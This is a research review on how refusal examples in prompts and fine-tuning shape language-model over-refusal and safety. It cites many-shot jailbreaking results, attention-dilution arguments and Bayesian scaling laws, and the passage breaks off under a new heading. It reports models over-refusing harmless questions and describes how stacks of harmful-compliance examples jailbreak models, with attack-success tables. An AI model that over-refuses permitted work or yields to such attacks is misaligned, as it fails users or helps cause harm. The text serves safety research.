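If the form of a refusal causes over-refusal, changing the form should reduce it. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* by dividing refusals into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, pairing the harmful requests with the statement, the rationale or both.

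Models trained on rationales alone answered many more harmless questions that sound harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the safe XSTest questions when trained on both parts, 48% when trained on the statement alone and 71% when trained on the rationale alone. In all three cases it answered only 2% or 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. On MaliciousInstruct, a second harmful set, it answered 2% when the training responses included a statement and 6% when they contained only rationales. The model still answered 74% of the safe XSTest questions when the rationales were cut to one sentence, about as long as the statements, so length doesn't explain the difference.

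Kim and Kim then added five examples to the prompts of untrained base models, three with harmful requests and two with ordinary ones. The table shows the share of requests the models answered. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless questions that sound harmful.

| Model | Response to the harmful examples | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
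| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement | 6% | 1% | 58% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale | 6% | 6% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 4% | 3% | 52% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement | 0% | 1% | 52% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Rationale | 0% | 4% | 72% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 0% | 4% | 49% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statement | 0% | 1% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rationale | 2% | 7% | 81% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Both | 1% | 3% | 63% | 58% |

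Replacing both parts with the rationale alone cut Llama's false refusals on XSTest from 48% to 19%. Safety fell slightly, since all three models answered 3 to 6 percentage points more of the MaliciousInstruct requests with rationales than with statements. For most developers, the drop in false refusals is probably worth this loss of safety.

The two ordinary examples didn't prevent false refusals. With statements in the prompt, the models still declined 35% to 48% of the harmless questions. We would expect this from the table of rules if the ordinary examples ruled out "refuse everything" but not "refuse anything that mentions danger".

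Another of Kim and Kim's training experiments supports this reading, because Llama partly learned to refuse in response to a word. They used rationales throughout but added the refusal statement only when a harmful request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as where to shoot a good photo, down from 88%. Its answer rate hardly changed for questions about drugs, killing and stealing, but it also fell for questions about money.

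A fixed opening can cause false refusals even when it is unrelated to refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale in the training data, the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a refusal statement. Replacing similar refusal statements with fifteen differently worded ones raised the share from 39% to 55%. The neutral opening had a weaker effect on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share fell from 65% to 54%.

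They also varied the number of refusals in training. When statement-only refusals increased from 256 to 2,048, the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 48% to 16%, while the share of harmful AdvBench requests it answered fell only from 3% to 1%. When the refusals included rationales, the XSTest share barely changed, from 71% to 70%. The extra statement-only refusals therefore made Llama much less useful but barely safer on AdvBench. Adding refusals to a prompt might have the same effect, but training changes the model's weights and prompting does not. Kim and Kim also didn't vary the number of examples in their prompts, which was always five.

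The statement-only models also handled jailbreaks worse. Averaged over four benchmarks, Mistral answered 27% of harmful requests after training on statements and 15% after training on rationales. Llama answered 25% and 20%, and Qwen showed no difference. At least in Mistral and Llama, learning the refusal sentence alone led to more refusals of harmless requests and fewer refusals of disguised harmful ones. This is consistent with poor transfer, but comparing two kinds of safety data doesn't show that either made a model less safe than no safety data.

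The prompt test has the same gap, because Kim and Kim did not run a version without examples. They also used base models, which have not learned from post-training what to refuse, and the prompt already asked for safe answers. A chat model might respond less to either kind of example. The rationales may help partly because they contain more than a refusal. In one, a bullied pupil asks about revenge and is advised to talk to a teacher, which is close to the partial help that OpenAI's newer training rewards.

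### Why safety might fall

If a model copies the form of the refusals in its prompt, it should refuse more. A model that simply repeated the answer it had seen twenty times would be very safe but useless, because it would refuse every request. This explanation therefore fits over-refusal well, and it also fits a safety rate that stops improving. It can't alone explain a safety rate that falls below the rate with no examples.

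The model may learn a rule that is too narrow and use it in place of its own judgement. Qwen3-30B might have learned to refuse tasks that look like the examples and to carry out everything else. This would explain its high safety on SODA, its low safety on AgentHarm and its very low over-refusal. However, a narrow rule would lower safety on AgentHarm only if it displaced the judgement the model already had. By itself, the rule would leave safety there about where it started, as would a vector that fails to transfer.

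Krishna Kumar's and Liu's results show that examples can override an ability a model already has. But their examples favoured wrong answers on the test items, whereas refusal examples favour the right answer to a harmful request. It is hard to see why examples that agree with the model's training would override it.

A model might also copy the form of its examples without making the same decision. Dai and Patel found that some models copy the format of their examples even when they refuse, while others drop it. An agent given refusal examples could copy the apology and then carry out the task anyway. Sun and colleagues' judge would rightly count that as unsafe. Reading Qwen3-30B's responses on AgentHarm would show whether this happened.

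Changing the twenty examples could test the narrow-rule idea. If Qwen3-30B refuses only requests that resemble the examples, replacing half of them with refusals of AgentHarm-style tasks that aren't in the test set should restore its safety on AgentHarm. Adding reasons to the refusals might also help, especially if the reasons are specific. In Kim and Kim's training tests, Llama answered 80% of the safe XSTest questions when the rationales named the requested action and 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". If neither change helped, an overly narrow rule would be an unlikely cause of the collapse.

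## Fourth explanation: added text crowds out the instruction

The fourth explanation is that refusal examples can weaken refusal by adding text to the prompt, whatever their content. A model divides a fixed amount of attention across its whole prompt, so a safety instruction may get a smaller share as the prompt grows. This would explain why safety can fall when a developer adds examples to an instruction. Under this explanation, safety would fall no lower than its level without the instruction, because crowding out the instruction can only remove its effect.

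### How attention divides

Before a model writes a token, each attention head scores every earlier token for relevance. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that sum to one. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its share is

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

Suppose one token scores 2 and three others score 0. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the first token's share is 7.39/10.39, or 71%. Ten more tokens with a score of 0 would cut that share to 7.39/20.39, or 36%, even though the first token's score is unchanged.

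Wang and colleagues apply this to an instruction of L₀ tokens followed by examples with a total length of L_F tokens. According to their "attention dilution bound", the instruction's expected share of attention scales as

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F).

Not counting the user's request, a 40-token instruction makes up 40/160, or 25%, of a prompt with 120 tokens of examples. With 2,000 tokens of examples, it makes up 40/2,040, or about 2%.

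Their proof shows only that added text must reduce the instruction's share of attention if the existing scores stay the same. To get the formula, we also have to assume that instruction tokens and example tokens attract about equal attention. If each instruction token had ten times the weight of an example token, the instruction would keep 77% of the attention beside 120 example tokens and 17% beside 2,000.

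### Uneven attention in trained models

Trained models spread attention unevenly. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium the first token of a text receives 52% of all attention, whatever that token is. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn this pattern because it prevents them from mixing information from different tokens too much.

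A rigorous version of the dilution argument exists, but it has little bearing on short prompts. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that no token's share of attention can exceed exp(δ)/n at the usual softmax setting, where n is the number of tokens and δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so every token's share must shrink towards zero in a long enough text. When they gave Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of code, δ averaged 5.7 across its attention heads, and exp(5.7) is about 300. At that value, the limit on the combined share of 40 instruction tokens is 40 × 300/n, which drops below 100% only when the prompt is longer than 12,000 tokens.

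A model can also offset dilution by giving the instruction a higher attention score. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the lead in score needed to keep a fixed share of attention grows only with the logarithm of the length. To keep half the attention, a 40-token instruction needs a lead of ln(120/40) = 1.1 beside 120 tokens of examples and ln(2,000/40) = 3.9 beside 2,000. Both leads are smaller than Gemma 2B's average gap. It is an open question whether models give safety instructions such a lead. Wang and colleagues leave the analysis of attention to future work.

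Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured more directly how a prompt's effect fades. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same text and tracked the difference between the model's internal states in the two runs. After t tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to t^(−α). Even dilution would give α = 1, but beyond the first layers of trained models α was about 0.55 to 0.7. At α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in text leaves 25% of the difference, compared with 10% under even dilution.

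So a prompt's influence does fade, but more slowly than the simple formula implies. Xiang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the prompts were ordinary sentences, so the influence of a safety instruction in a large chat model may fade at a different rate. Xiang also found that boosting attention to an instruction made models follow it better, though they began to repeat its wording.

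### Pushed into the middle?

Wang and colleagues' second argument is that refusal examples push a task-style instruction into the middle of the prompt, where it is subject to the "lost in the middle" effect. The usual test of this effect uses a prompt with twenty documents, one of which holds the answer. Models tend to do worse when that document is in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on current models.

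Their set-up makes this explanation implausible. The instruction comes first, then the examples, then the request, so adding examples can't push the instruction towards the middle of the prompt. If the instruction has 40 tokens and the request has 60, the centre of the instruction is 20% of the way through the prompt. Adding 120 tokens of examples moves it to about 9%.

Later work on the effect doesn't support this explanation either. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found the effect in inputs that filled up to about half of a model's context window. In longer inputs, models increasingly favoured text near the end. That could weaken an instruction at the start of a very long conversation, but three short examples take up only a few per cent of even Llama-2's 4,096-token window.

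Researchers disagree about the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) traces the effect to the model's architecture and says it is present before any training, while *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to the kinds of retrieval that training requires. In both accounts, models favour the beginning of a prompt, where the instruction sits.

### Why role-style prompts should suffer too

In most of Wang and colleagues' non-reasoning models, role-style prompts gained from refusal examples. The dilution formula, which depends only on length, predicts that the role-style prompt would lose slightly more than the task-style prompt. The role-style prompt has 22 words and the task-style prompt has 26, so with three 22-word examples, the formula gives them 25% and 28% of the attention.

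Wang and colleagues reply that examples reinforce a statement of identity. If a prompt tells the model that it is a safe assistant, examples of an assistant behaving safely strengthen the inference that the model should do the same. The researchers add that a role-style prompt spreads its meaning over several words, such as "safe", "helpful" and "assistant", while a task-style prompt depends on one explicit instruction that other text can easily disrupt.

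This reply is unconvincing because the two prompts are too similar. Both tell the model to refuse harmful requests, and both contain the words "helpful" and "safe". Refusal examples should therefore reinforce either prompt, as the Bayesian account predicts. Wang and colleagues also attribute the role-style prompt's resilience to its position at the start of the context, but the task-style prompt is in the same position.

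This explanation also fits poorly with the results from the reasoning model. A chain of thought adds text between the instruction and the answer. If it runs to 1,000 tokens, a 40-token instruction has a share of 3.8% by the time the answer begins, and adding 120 tokens of refusal examples lowers that only to 3.4%. The formula therefore predicts that examples matter less in reasoning mode. Instead, refusal examples weakened Qwen3-8B's refusal more with reasoning than without it, under both kinds of prompt.

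### Instructions that fade during a conversation

The best evidence that instructions lose influence comes from long conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one requiring answers in French. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who measured task vectors.) At each round, the researchers replaced the incoming message with a test question and used a short program to score how well the answer followed the instruction.

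Over eight rounds, Llama-2-70B-Chat followed its own system prompt less and less and gradually adopted its partner's instruction. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10%. These conversations contained competing instructions as well as more text, so we can't attribute the decline to length alone.

Li and colleagues also tracked the share of attention that one head in Llama-2-7B gave to the system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. If every added token diluted attention equally, the share would decline smoothly, whoever wrote the text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own text stays close to the system prompt in its internal space, whereas a user's text adds new directions that draw attention away. If they are right, the source of the added text matters as well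 as its length.

They then tried increasing attention to the system prompt with a method called split-softmax. It raises the prompt's share of attention, π, to the power k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other shares so that the total stays the same. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. For the same loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, split-softmax kept the model following the instruction at least as well as repeating the system prompt did. The result suggests that attention to an instruction affects how well the model follows it. It is weaker evidence that lost attention caused the original drift, because increasing attention could help even if the drift had another cause.

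Researchers have since found similar drift elsewhere. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models of several architectures follow instructions less well as conversations lengthen. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work in which drift also depended on the kind of conversation, and was greatest when the model discussed its own nature or the user was vulnerable.

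When an instruction loses its effect, the model should return to how it behaves without one, which isn't always less safe. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) gave models personas and found that their answers became safer over long dialogues, approaching the safety of the same models with no persona. Wang and colleagues' task-style results fit this pattern, because adding refusal examples never lowered a model's safety rate below its rate with no system prompt. Qwen3-30B's sharp drop on AgentHarm is harder to explain this way, because a safety instruction would have to account for at least 41 points of the model's original 63% safety rate.

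### Longer prompts in a red-teaming contest

Adding text to a prompt doesn't reliably weaken it in adversarial use. *Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, analyses a contest where 247 participants wrote prompts to attack or defend models. Across 29,084 matches, participants lengthened a prompt more than 1,000 times. The median change in score was zero, but 11% to 17% of the expansions led to a severe collapse, and the worst lowered the score by more than half of the possible total.

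The results don't fit dilution alone, which would produce small losses in most cases and larger ones as more text was added. For attack prompts, moderate expansions did less damage than small ones, while very large expansions did much more. Medium-length defence prompts lost the most. If participants added similar amounts of text, the formula predicts that the shortest prompts would lose the most, because adding 120 tokens leaves a 40-token prompt with 25% of the attention and a 400-token prompt with 77%.

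The contest is only indirect evidence about refusal examples, because the study counted all added text without separating out examples of refusing. Participants also chose when to lengthen their prompts, and may have done so because they were already losing. The results are a good reason to retest a defence after every addition, but they don't show that refusal examples caused any of the collapses.

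### Would neutral text do the same damage?

If examples weaken refusal only by taking up space, neutral text of the same length, such as a passage about gardening, should weaken it just as much. None of the other three explanations predicts this, because such a passage isn't evidence that the prompt is a red-team transcript, gives the model little push towards or away from refusing, and doesn't show it the form of a refusal.

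The closest test of this prediction measured retrieval rather than refusal. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement giving "the secret code of the river" in a long prompt and asked for the code. With neutral filler such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was instead made up of statements in the same format, accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Statements that gave the river a different code caused most of the drop.

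Across five small models, the share of attention left on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in losses, while length explained at most 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until that share fell to about 35%, then failed quickly. Added text can therefore crowd out information, but competing text does this far more than neutral text.

This version of the explanation fits refusal examples poorly because, unlike examples of harmful compliance, they don't contradict an instruction to refuse. If attention moves from that instruction to three examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests, it is hard to see why the model should become less safe.

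Neutral text can still hurt performance on some tasks. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found losses on reasoning and coding even when they hid the padding from attention, so length can lower performance even when attention isn't diluted. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B did nearly as well on most kinds of task after a long conversation as after a single message, provided the user's instructions hadn't changed. But its score on school mathematics fell from 95% to 67% whether or not the instructions had changed.

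The closest test of this explanation for refusal itself is Wang and colleagues' comparison of refusal examples with benign ones. Under the task-style prompt, the average losses were similar, roughly as we would expect if added text crowds out the instruction. Wang and colleagues attribute the small difference to the refusal examples being longer, but in their list of prompts the refusal example has 22 words and the benign example has 25. Individual models also differed too much for length to be the main cause. Llama-2 lost 9.7 points with benign examples and nothing with refusals, while Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern. In Sun and colleagues' agents, ordinary completed tasks took up more space than refusals and still raised average safety.

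A direct test would add three refusal examples after the task-style prompt in one condition and neutral prose with the same number of tokens in another. A third condition would repeat the instruction after the refusal examples. If crowding out is the cause, the refusals and the prose should lower safety equally, and repeating the instruction should recover most of the lost safety. If only the refusals lower safety, their content must be responsible.

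## Do refusal examples gain strength with number as harmful ones do?

Harmful-compliance examples keep gaining strength as their number grows into the hundreds, whereas refusal examples usually have most of their effect within the first few. The four explanations predict different patterns. If the model treats examples as evidence, both kinds should follow the same rule and differ only in where the model starts. If the model averages the examples' effects, or mainly learns the form of an answer, both kinds should level off early. If added text crowds out an instruction, extra refusal examples shouldn't help at all.

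### How harmful examples accumulate

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, up to 205 examples of compliance with harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer in four categories of request.

| Harmful examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated | Average |
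|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% | 59.2% |

Eight examples had almost no effect, while 205 drew harmful answers to most requests in three of the categories. The rates of harmful answers were still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

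Newer models show the same trend. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested seven models that accept both text and images. In their text attacks, twelve harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 10.8% to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% for Gemini 3.5. These attacks also altered the wording, so we can't compare the rates directly with Claude 2.0's.

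Harmful examples need variety as well as number to carry over to a new kind of request. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content after examples drawn only from the discrimination category, the attack failed. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself.

### Intercept and slope

The negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer changes more regularly than these rates. Anil and colleagues found that after n examples it follows

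NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K.

This is the power law that Ackerman and Panickssery later confirmed on Llama, with an added constant, K. As before, C sets the intercept (the starting improbability) and α sets the slope (the speed of learning). The negative log-likelihood never falls below K, so if K is 2, the answer's typical probability stays below e^(−2), or about 14%, however long the prompt is.

Suppose K is 0 and α is 0.5, so the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is C/√n. If C is 8, 64 examples bring the NLL down to 1, a probability of 37%. If training doubles C to 16, that takes 256 examples, four times as many. In general, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), which is 16 when α is 0.25. Raising C therefore protects a model only until attackers can use longer prompts. If α were 0, adding examples would have no effect.

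The formula gives an infinite value at n = 0, so the intercept describes a prompt with one example. Anil and colleagues also fitted a version that stays finite at n = 0 by replacing n with 1 + n/n₀, where n₀ is a constant.

They also show that averaging can produce a power law, which is relevant to the idea that examples shift the model's internal state. In a simplified transformer where one attention head averages a vector from each example, the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Claude 2.0's rates don't follow this curve well. A 1/n curve through the averages for 128 and 205 examples gives 11% at 64 examples, but the measured average was 29%.

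The 1/n approximation holds only for long prompts, so the poor fit doesn't rule out averaging. But with averaging, the effect would have levelled off long before 205 examples unless the rest of the prompt carried as much weight as many dozens of examples. In that case, refusal examples should also keep gaining strength over dozens of examples. In Sun and colleagues' Llama agents, though, most of the rise in over-refusal came within the first five. The models differ, so this is only suggestive, but averaging alone doesn't easily explain both patterns.

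### What training changes

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary post-training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised the intercept for harmful behaviour and left the slope unchanged. Harmful answers became less probable at the start, but each additional example had as much effect as before. Among models of different sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, larger ones tended to have steeper slopes, so they learned harmful behaviour from examples faster.

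Anil and colleagues then trained a model directly against the attack by fine-tuning it on prompts with up to ten examples, some good and some harmful, always followed by a good final answer. When they tested the model with up to 30 harmful examples, the intercept had risen again, but the slope had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on such prompts gave the same result.

Unlike the slope for harmful answers, the slope for good answers fell to about zero as fine-tuning progressed. After that, more good examples did not make a good answer more probable, because the training had already taught the model what they would have shown it. This happened both with ordinary questions and with harmful requests that received good answers, which are essentially refusal examples. Good examples evidently had some effect before the training, since the slope had to fall to reach zero.

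The total that Anil and colleagues report is a poor measure of how often a model refuses. They summed the negative log-likelihood over every token of a scripted answer, and for good answers to harmful requests the total was around 100. Nearly all of that comes from the choice of words, because even a model that is certain to refuse can phrase its refusal in many ways. The total would fall by only ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.04, if the chance of refusing rose from 95% to 99%, and would rise by only 0.17 if that chance dropped from 95% to 80%.

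Neither change would be visible on a total of 100. The flat slope is good evidence that the examples had stopped teaching the model how to word its answers, but it shows little about how often the model refused and can't rule out a moderate loss.

### One rule with two starting points

A flat slope also doesn't mean that the model learns from refusals by a different rule. A model that already expects to refuse has little to learn from another refusal. Arora and colleagues' Bayesian scaling law shows how much difference the starting point can make. It gives the probability of the demonstrated behaviour after n examples as

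p(n) = [P₊^(wn+1) · ρ₊ + P₋^(wn+1) · ρ₋] / [P₊^(wn) · ρ₊ + P₋^(wn) · ρ₋].

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the concept behind the examples, and ρ₋ is the prior probability of the alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the behaviour under each concept, and w measures how much the model learns from one example.

Suppose P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.05 and w is 0.25. Each example then doubles the odds of the concept it supports, because (0.8/0.05)^0.25 = 2. The table uses these invented values for both kinds of example and changes only the prior.

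| Examples | Harmful compliance (prior 0.001) | Refusal (prior 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% |
| 5 | 7% | 80% |
| 10 | 43% | 80% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% |

Harmful examples add 75 points and refusals add about 4, although the two kinds of example carry equally strong evidence. Almost all of the refusals' effect comes from the first five, while most of the harmful examples' effect comes after that.

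The Bayesian formula fits real models about as well as other formulas. Arora and colleagues tested it on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. Its average error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve. For small models trained on synthetic text, they also fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula predicted best, with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law. Because other formulas fit equally well, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

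They also used the formula to study why suppressed behaviour comes back. They trained small models on text from five sources and then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning sharply lowered the priors of the other four sources but barely affected what the models had learned about them, so examples could bring the old behaviour back. Erasing what the models had learned took more fine-tuning, and larger models needed more than smaller ones.

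Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. The post-trained version had lower priors for harmful behaviour than the base version, but with enough examples the harmful concept still became dominant in both. This matches Anil and colleagues' finding that training raises the intercept but doesn't change the slope.

Other evidence links a high starting point to early levelling off. Bigelow and colleagues mostly studied personas that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was unlikely to adopt, but also tested traits it was more likely to show, such as an interest in science. For some of these traits, the probability rose more sharply or levelled off earlier.

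If the starting point matters this much, refusal examples should help most where a model starts out unsafe. Sun and colleagues' AgentHarm results mostly fit this. Twenty refusal examples removed about 90% of the unsafe outcomes for the two Llama models, which started at 27% and 35% safety. They removed only between a quarter and a half for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B, which started between 61% and 74%. These three models still had plenty of room to improve, so a high starting point can't be the only reason that refusal examples stop helping.

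### Training that flattened the slope

Later training has reduced the slope for harmful behaviour, so the asymmetry is not a fixed property of language models. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts, some of them ordinary conversations and others long runs of harmful or insulting examples followed by an appropriate final response.

For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to an effectively flat 0.001 per doubling of the number of examples. On two of the three sets of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's slope was slightly positive, meaning that harmful answers became slightly less likely as harmful examples accumulated. With 48 examples, the share of responses a judge model rated appropriate rose from 56% to 98% on one harmful set and from 4% to 100% on insults. Over-refusal fell, and the model could still learn a new task from examples.

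Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded where Anil and colleagues' failed because half of their attack prompts used unfamiliar labels for the speakers, which helped the training carry over to new cases. Prompt length may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested on up to 48 and trained on prompts at least that long. Their flat slopes may therefore not extend to much longer prompts. On the third harmful set the slope was still −0.011, and they projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, which would need a context window four times the model's.

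### Twenty refusals against 205 harmful examples

Anil and colleagues also tested refusal examples as a defence. They recorded twenty of Claude 2.0's refusals, checked them by hand and placed them before prompts containing 8 to 205 harmful examples. With 205 harmful examples, attack success fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning that the question might be a trick reduced it to 2%.

According to the main text, these figures are for deceptive requests, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, since 61% is close to the earlier average of 59% and well below the 73% for deceptive requests. With 256 questions, the standard error of the 7-point difference is about 4 points if we treat the two runs as independent. The reduction at that length could therefore be due to chance, although Anil and colleagues found small reductions at every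 length they tried.

The harmful examples outnumbered the refusals by ten to one, so this result is weaker evidence that refusal examples are weak than it first appears. In the earlier test without a defence, going from 128 to 205 harmful examples raised average success by 13 points. At that rate, a 7-point cut offsets about 40 harmful examples, or two for every refusal. This estimate is very rough, but it doesn't suggest that a refusal has less effect than a harmful example. Anil and colleagues accept that adding more refusals might counter a longer attack, but they consider it impractical to adjust a defence to each attack's length.

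The comparison with the warning isn't entirely fair either, because the warning appeared both before the examples and after the final question, while the refusals appeared only at the start. Placement can matter a great deal, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed by putting a single refusal after the request.

Zhang and colleagues' figures let us compare the results of adding four more harmful examples to text attacks that already contained four with those of adding four safe examples instead. They count refusals among the safe examples.

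| Model | Attack success with 4 harmful examples | With 4 more harmful | With 4 safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.5% | 53.1% | 38.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 43.5% | 50.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 35.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini-3.5 | 37.6% | 40.1% | 30.1% |

Across seven models, the extra harmful examples raised attack success by an average of 8.2 points, and the safe ones lowered it by 4.9. The effects varied widely between models. Safe examples barely changed attack success for GPT-5.4, but for Gemini-3.5 they had a larger effect than the harmful ones. The comparison combines two experiments, so other differences between them may affect the figures.

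In a separate test of in-context defence on Qwen3-VL-8B, refusal examples lowered the success of text attacks by 9 to 12 points on three sets of harmful requests. Harmful examples thus had a modest advantage when the numbers were equal, but a much smaller one than Anil and colleagues' figures of 61% and 54% seem to suggest.

### Good examples in models with room to improve

Base models can also be used to check whether good examples stop helping only because the model is already good. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried to turn base models into useful assistants using examples alone. They measured helpfulness, not safety, on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers to a question and its follow-up from 1 to 10.

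The base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on first questions with no examples and 6.95 with three standard ones. When Zhao and colleagues added randomly chosen examples from a high-quality dataset, the score stopped improving at about 30 examples and dropped slightly beyond 100. The post-trained version scored 8.27, so the base model still had plenty of room to improve when it levelled off. Early learning of the form can explain this, whereas a high starting score can't. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the examples mostly teach the style of a response.

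The choice of examples mattered more than adding dozens. Adding one carefully chosen fourth example raised Llama's score from 6.95 to 7.61. With up to about 50 examples, prompting Mistral-7B worked about as well as fine-tuning it on the same number. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving the model, so the additional examples contained useful information that the model didn't pick up from its prompt.

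Scores on follow-up questions kept falling as the number of examples grew, eventually dropping below the level without examples. According to Zhao and colleagues, this happened because each example contained only one question and answer, so the models learned to respond in the same way even when a conversation continued.

Adding a second question and answer to each of the three standard examples raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 5.17 without examples. Mistral's score rose only from 5.55 to 5.68, which was also its score without examples. The lack of a second turn in the original examples therefore seems to explain much of the problem for Llama and less of it for Mistral.

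### Why a loss needs something more

If a model is already very likely to refuse, a twentieth refusal example may add nothing. This doesn't explain why refusal would weaken, because in Arora and colleagues' formula repeated refusals never make refusal less probable. A long run of refusals also doesn't weaken refusal in every model. Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct long conversations made up of harmful requests and refusals, and neither the original nor the fine-tuned model then produced a truly inappropriate answer. Without examples, the original model had handled at least 92% of the same kinds of request appropriately, so this test could have shown a large loss but only a small gain.

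Refusal examples can lower safety overall if they also have a harmful side effect that keeps growing with their number. Suppose n examples add 10 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) points of safety, a gain that levels off quickly, while the side effect subtracts 0.5 points per example. The net gain is 4.5 points with one example, peaks at 7.4 with four and returns to zero at twenty. With thirty examples, safety is 5 points below where it started. If the model is already so safe that the examples add almost nothing, even the first one lowers safety.

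This explains a reversal more simply than the three-concept version of the Bayesian account does. The early levelling off supports half of this explanation, but we still need evidence that adding examples has a downside. When Zhang and colleagues added eight safe examples to every prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on general benchmarks fell slightly, from 72.1 to 70.4. In Wang and colleagues' tests, even benign examples usually lowered safety under the task-style prompt. Neither result shows that the downside keeps growing with the number of examples.

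For Qwen3-30B, the loss would have to be much larger on AgentHarm, at least 41 points for twenty examples, and small on SODA, where the same kind of examples made the model safer. The closest parallel is in Zhao and colleagues' follow-up scores, where good examples did harm in a situation they didn't cover. If the same thing happened to Qwen3-30B, the loss should depend on both the number of examples and how far the task differs from them.

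One experiment could test whether adding refusal examples has little benefit because the model already refuses most harmful requests, or because the examples also have an effect that weakens refusal. A researcher could choose harmful requests that a model refuses about half the time, so that refusal can move equally far in either direction, and put 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 examples before them. One series would use refusals and another would use harmful compliance. If both kinds changed the log-odds of refusal by similar amounts, the high starting rate of refusal would account for most of the asymmetry. If the refusals raised the log-odds at first and then lowered them, the examples would have to have a weakening effect, and the number at which the decline began would show how quickly that effect grows.

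## Which part of an example matters, and where it stands

The explanations also differ on which part of an example matters. If examples act as evidence, the requests should matter as well as the responses. If the model copies a form, the wording of the responses should matter most. If added text crowds out an instruction, only length should matter. The two largest experiments that separate these parts used examples in which the assistant helps, so their results apply only indirectly to refusal examples.

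### Benign and harmful examples in one prompt

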